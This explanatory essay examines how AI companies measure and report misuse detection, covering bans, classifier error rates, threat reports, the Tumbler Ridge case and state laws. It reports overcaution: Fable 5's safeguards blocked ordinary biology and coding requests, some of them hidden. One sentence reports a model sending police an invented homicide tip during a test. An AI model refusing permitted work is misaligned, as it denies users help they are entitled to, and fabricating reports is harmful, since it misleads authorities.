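The number of wrongful bans is just as unclear. If every successful appeal corrected a real mistake, at least 42,000 bans were wrong. If the people who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because someone who runs fake accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal, but the published figures don't rule it out. Anthropic could narrow the range by having someone review a few hundred randomly chosen bans.

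OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists government requests for data and reports of child abuse for the same six months, but not the number of bans or appeals. Anthropic publishes more figures than OpenAI, which is the main reason its figures raise more questions.

### Reports of child abuse

American technology companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports between January and June 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079.

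OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, but that figure is not a count of offenders or children. OpenAI says it may report the same user or image more than once, and the total includes follow-up reports with extra information. Reports also vary in size. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) puts the total from all sources at 21.3 million for 2025, and NCMEC counted 61.8 million files in the reports from online services, or roughly three per report. OpenAI's reports contain about one file each, so the number of reports is a poor way to compare it with other companies.

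Anthropic's breakdown shows that 12,614 of its reports, or 84%, came from hash matching, a form of data matching in which software compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known images. A machine learning classifier, a model that sorts material into categories, accounted for 2,018 reports of images not on any list, and another 193 reports concerned offences such as grooming. The three categories add up to 254 fewer than the stated total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference on the page. Its figure of 5,005 for the second half of 2025 counted pieces of content rather than reports, so comparing the two figures can't establish whether reports tripled.

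The totals do not show how many reports helped the police. *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study based partly on interviews with police officers, found that officers were overwhelmed by reports and struggled to tell which would lead to a child in danger. Most of those reports came from social media companies, but more reports from chatbot companies could easily make the problem worse. A company that wants to show that its reports are useful should ask the police how many led to an investigation and publish the answer, even if it covers only a sample.

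### A threat report on two influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes one group of banned accounts in Russia and another in Iran. The Russian operators mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They appear to have controlled a research centre there through an invented director called Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees seem to have done their research in good faith, without knowing whom they worked for. The Iranian operators wrote articles about the US–Iran war under seven fake names.

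The report is good evidence that both campaigns existed. OpenAI could read what the operators typed, and according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), the Russians discussed wages, hiring and firing. Other evidence is public. Almost 100 articles appeared under the Iranian operation's fake names, and a fake audio clip forced the Bolivian government to deny that it was about to shut off the water in La Paz.

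The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI also rightly concluded that these claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A fraud unit that reports to a minister has much the same incentive to exaggerate as propagandists who report to a boss.

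OpenAI rated the Russian operation's impact 5 on a scale of 1 to 6, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted. It rated the Iranian articles 4 and the Iranians' social media comments 2. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) attributes the Russian operation's high rating to a politician's public response. The operators said they had tricked schools in Peru into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. After a Polish news report on one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland.

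The scale therefore measures how far a story travelled, not whether it changed anyone's mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats it as an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion at all. A high rating also makes the company's own work look more important, although in this case the press coverage and official denials support the rating.

The report cannot show what OpenAI missed. The company has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, which would be three-quarters of them if there were 40 in total, but only 1% if there were 3,000. The 30 are also unlikely to be typical. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians' use of AI to save work had helped get them caught. OpenAI might have found no trace of an operation that used ChatGPT less.

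Readers also cannot tell whether OpenAI closed any accounts by mistake. Outsiders can check a published article, but not whether a particular account belonged to the people who wrote it. OpenAI was somewhat cautious about attribution, though. It did not name a Russian agency, and it said the Iranian group resembled a commercial contractor that it could not identify.

The effect on the operators is the hardest part to judge. In most cases OpenAI did not see the Russians using its models to produce campaign material, so losing their accounts may have deprived them of little more than a quick way to write memos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that such groups may use several companies' models at different stages of their work. A ban proves that OpenAI stopped serving these customers, but a claim that it "disrupted" the operation needs further evidence, such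 as whether articles stopped appearing under the seven names.

Anthropic's September report tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it, by looking at the speed, scale and depth of each operation. That is the right thing to estimate, but the estimates are largely expert judgement, because nobody can watch the same hackers carry out the same attack without Claude.

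### Screening 100 million conversations

Threat reports describe a handful of cases, but the systems behind them must search a very large number of conversations. Suppose a company screens 100 million conversations and 1,000 of them involve serious misuse. Its detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations, which would be excellent for most fraud systems. A second review then keeps 90% of the correct flags and clears 99% of the wrong ones.

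| Stage | Serious misuse | Harmless conversations | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Screened | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Upheld by the second review | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |

The second review improves precision about fiftyfold, but most of the people still flagged are innocent, and it raises the number of missed cases from 100 to 190.

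If people did the second review at five minutes per flag, it would take about 8,400 hours, so a company with 100 million conversations a week would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. A second model would be cheaper, but it may share the first one's mistakes. If the second review clears only 90% of the wrong flags, 10,000 remain and precision falls to 7.5%.

The figure of 1,000 serious cases is also a guess. With the original second review, precision would be 89% if there were 10,000 and about 7% if there were 100.

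The harm depends on what the company does with the 1,810 upheld flags. If it refuses to answer one question from each person flagged, about 1,000 innocent people lose a few minutes. If it bans everyone flagged, those innocent people may lose access to their work. If it reports everyone flagged to the police, officers will receive the private conversations of about 1,000 innocent people.

### Published error rates for classifiers

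Some companies do publish rates measured on real use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also works in two stages. The first check uses little computing power, and the second, which uses more, examines only what the first marks as suspicious. In one version, the first check passed on about 10% of traffic. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system.

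A fall from 0.38% to 0.05% means 50,000 flags per 100 million exchanges instead of 380,000. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% by running the system in the background, where it could flag an exchange without blocking it. They call this figure a refusal rate in their abstract, but "flag rate" is more accurate, and it includes both correct and incorrect flags.

The system flagged 50,000 of 100 million exchanges, so its false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. That is impressive, but precision could still be very low. If only 1,000 of the exchanges involved such weapons, at most 2% of the flags could be right. In a separate test of protection, the researchers had people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system. That test was demanding, but it doesn't measure what share of real misuse the system catches.

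Companies more often publish results on test prompts, which don't measure how much misuse they catch in practice. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it chose difficult prompts that its existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also tests the model without the other safeguards used in ChatGPT. The failure rate on such a test, whether 10% or 1%, is therefore not the share of dangerous requests that succeed in actual use.

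OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles challenging requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. The comparison is useful because both models took the same sort of test, but it describes only relative progress and doesn't estimate how many mistakes either model makes in a day.

How a tester counts refusals also matters. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on 844 biological sequences, some toxins and some harmless, and recorded how often each model refused to assess a sequence.

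| Model | Refused to assess a toxin | Refused to assess a harmless sequence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

When a model refuses to examine a sequence, a tester could leave the refusal out of the results or count it as a detected hazard. The share of toxins that the models appear to catch is about ten times higher when refusals count as detections. *BioFirewall* favours leaving them out, because a refusal does not show that the model recognised a toxin. A company that cares only about withholding help could reasonably count them, as long as it also reports how many harmless sequences its model refused.

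Haiku's false positive rate for hazards was zero only because it never identified a hazard. It flagged just one sequence, a harmless one, for supposedly containing invalid codes. Opus looks much better. If half the sequences were toxins, 92% of its refusals would be correct, but that share would fall to about 1% if only one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin. Most biologists work with harmless sequences, so the share of correct refusals they see would be closer to 1%.

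### Biologists and programmers who were blocked

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its classifiers check each request and pass suspicious ones to a less capable model, which the company calls a fallback. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

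Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar "safety margin" for computer security, in which classifiers block requests the company knows are probably harmless. The margin was much larger than for any earlier model. Later in June, Anthropic added a classifier that, by its own account, flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected complaints from users whose harmless requests Fable 5 had refused. Anthropic had said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That could mean up to 5 million of every 100 million sessions, almost all of them presumably harmless. The rate is also up to 100 times the 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, although a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's safeguards cover more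 subjects.

Anthropic had also hidden one set of safeguards, which limited the model's help with developing advanced AI. After researchers complained, it made the safeguards visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hidden safeguards make the number of complaints an even poorer guide to the number of mistakes.

In August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the biology classifier's rules and cut biology-related fallbacks, or blocked requests, by about 85% in its testing. That is an improvement for patients and students, but professional biologists still could not use the model for subjects such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic said the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful requests, but it didn't report what share of them the classifier misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it blocks fewer harmless requests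 because it is more accurate or partly because it lets more harmful ones through.

The company defends the original restrictions by arguing that help with a biological weapon could lead to a catastrophe. The cost rule supports this up to a point. If preventing one case of serious misuse does a million times as much good as a fallback does harm, a fallback is worthwhile whenever the chance of misuse is above about one in a million. Most people who get an answer from a slightly weaker model lose very little, but a scientist whose whole job falls inside the blocked area loses much more. That is a good reason to verify such people and give them separate access, as Anthropic has begun to do.

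Security specialists have the same difficulty, because finding a weakness to fix it can look like finding it to attack. On a help page, Anthropic lists building malware and exploits among the requests that trigger a fallback in Fable 5 and 5.1, and promises fewer false positives. To test that promise, an outsider would need the share of fallbacks that were mistaken, measured the same way before and after each change.

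### The Tumbler Ridge account

In the most serious documented failure, OpenAI's systems correctly flagged an account for possible violent misuse in June 2025, and the company banned it. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

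CP24 (2026) reports that OpenAI staff considered referring the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account to the police and decided against it. The company's standard for referral was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* notes that this threshold was higher than the one for a ban. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

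The ban did not keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter off ChatGPT. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered a second account only after the police had named her. (CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, refers to "various accounts".) Enforcement statistics would still count the first account as a successful ban, even though a company could ban every dangerous user it detects without preventing any violence.

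That does not mean OpenAI should report every worrying account. If 10,000 accounts a year contained similar violent scenarios and ten of their owners went on to attack someone, reporting every account would give the police 999 innocent people to investigate for every dangerous one. The police could not investigate them all thoroughly, and some would be writing fiction or seeking help with frightening thoughts. Reporting could save lives, but nobody knows whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented this attack.

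Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's executives and said after the meeting that he was disappointed. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argued that companies should disclose more about how they decide when to report users, instead of sending more conversations to the police. Geist is right that transparency is the first step. One terrible case shows that the threshold for reporting can fail but not how often, and without that information a lower threshold might do more harm than good.

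Independent experts could test the decision more fairly, without hindsight, by reviewing the account mixed in with, say, 200 others that OpenAI had banned for similar reasons. They would not be told what any of the owners did later. If most experts would have referred this account but few of the others, the company made an avoidable mistake. If they would have referred 150 of the 200 others, the account probably did not stand out, and OpenAI could have caught it only by reporting many harmless people too.

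### A disclosure that outsiders could check

A company could publish enough information to test its claims without naming any users. The table uses the detector that screens 100 million conversations as an example, with invented results for the outside review, planted tests, appeals and detection times.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Denominators | 100 million conversations screened, 100,900 flagged, 1,810 upheld and their accounts banned |
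| Sampled precision | Outside reviewers agreed with 179 of 400 randomly chosen bans (45%, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 50%) |
| Planted tests | Outsiders planted 200 cases and the system caught 162 (81%, with an interval of 76% to 86%) |
| Appeals | 300 people appealed, 220 won, 60 lost and 20 were waiting |
| Time to detection | Half of the confirmed misusers lost their accounts within 4 days of the first violation, and 90% within 30 days |

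The company should give these figures separately for broad types of misuse, because a total that combined millions of spam accounts with a few dozen attempts to build weapons would depend almost entirely on spam. It should also report how many accounts its staff considered referring to the police, how many they referred, and what the police did.

Planted tests are especially important here because the detector misses 100 cases among nearly 100 million unflagged conversations. Reviewers using a random sample would have to read about a million private conversations to find one missed case.

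Outsiders should handle at least some appeals. In the European Union, people can take disputes with social media platforms to independent bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, or 52% for removed content alone. People with strong cases are more likely to seek an outside review, so these are not the platforms' overall error rates. But they are high enough to suggest that a company reviewing its own decisions, as Anthropic did for its 10.6% figure, may overlook many mistakes.

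How quickly a company detects misuse matters because an account it closes after a year may already have done its damage. The publication date of a threat report does not show when the company first noticed the problem. According to CyberScoop, in March a fact-checker examined a false story that OpenAI linked to the Russian campaign. OpenAI published its report about seven months later, in October, but may have closed the accounts much earlier. Delays also matter when the AI itself misbehaves. According to Bot Mutiny, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide during a test, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

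### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Privacy is a strong objection to some kinds of checking. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal problems, and an outside reviewer who reads 400 flagged conversations to measure precision will read those of about 220 innocent people. Reviewers could read the conversations on the company's own computers, with names removed, and see only the part that led to the ban. The company has already examined these conversations, so the added intrusion is small. Reading a million unflagged conversations to estimate recall would be very hard to justify.

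Companies may also object that disclosure would help attackers. This is a good reason not to publish the classifier's rules, its threshold or the planted cases, but a much weaker reason to withhold overall precision or the number of successful appeals, since knowing that 45% of bans are correct doesn't tell anyone how to avoid one. Recall and detection times are more sensitive, because poor results for one type of misuse could attract people to it. Companies could publish these in broad categories some months later and give the details to an auditor in confidence. Anthropic has already published how often its weapons classifiers flag real traffic, so at least one company evidently considers some of these numbers safe to release.

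Cost is the least convincing objection a large company can raise. If each review takes half an hour, reviewing 400 files takes 200 hours, while reviewing every flag would take 8,400. Planted tests cost more because the testers need to know the subject, and tests involving weapons require strict security. A small company could reasonably do less. Reviewing 100 bans a year, for example, would still be enough to show whether most of them were wrong.

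### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but none of the duties described here requires a company to publish the precision or recall of its misuse detection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing the most serious risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

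These laws focus on catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack on the scale of Tumbler Ridge would fall below that threshold, and wrongly banning a biologist would fall far below it. The state can learn about one serious failure from an incident report, but not how many smaller ones the company missed.

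The EU's Digital Services Act is more useful for checking such claims, because it requires the services it covers to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. But its coverage of chatbots is limited. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers automated detection and user reports, but only for certain features of Claude.ai.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. How much the audits reveal about misuse detection may depend on what developers promise in their frameworks. An auditor can test a commitment to catch 80% of planted cases, but if a developer commits only to monitoring for misuse, the auditor may be able to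 confirm little more than that the monitoring software is running.
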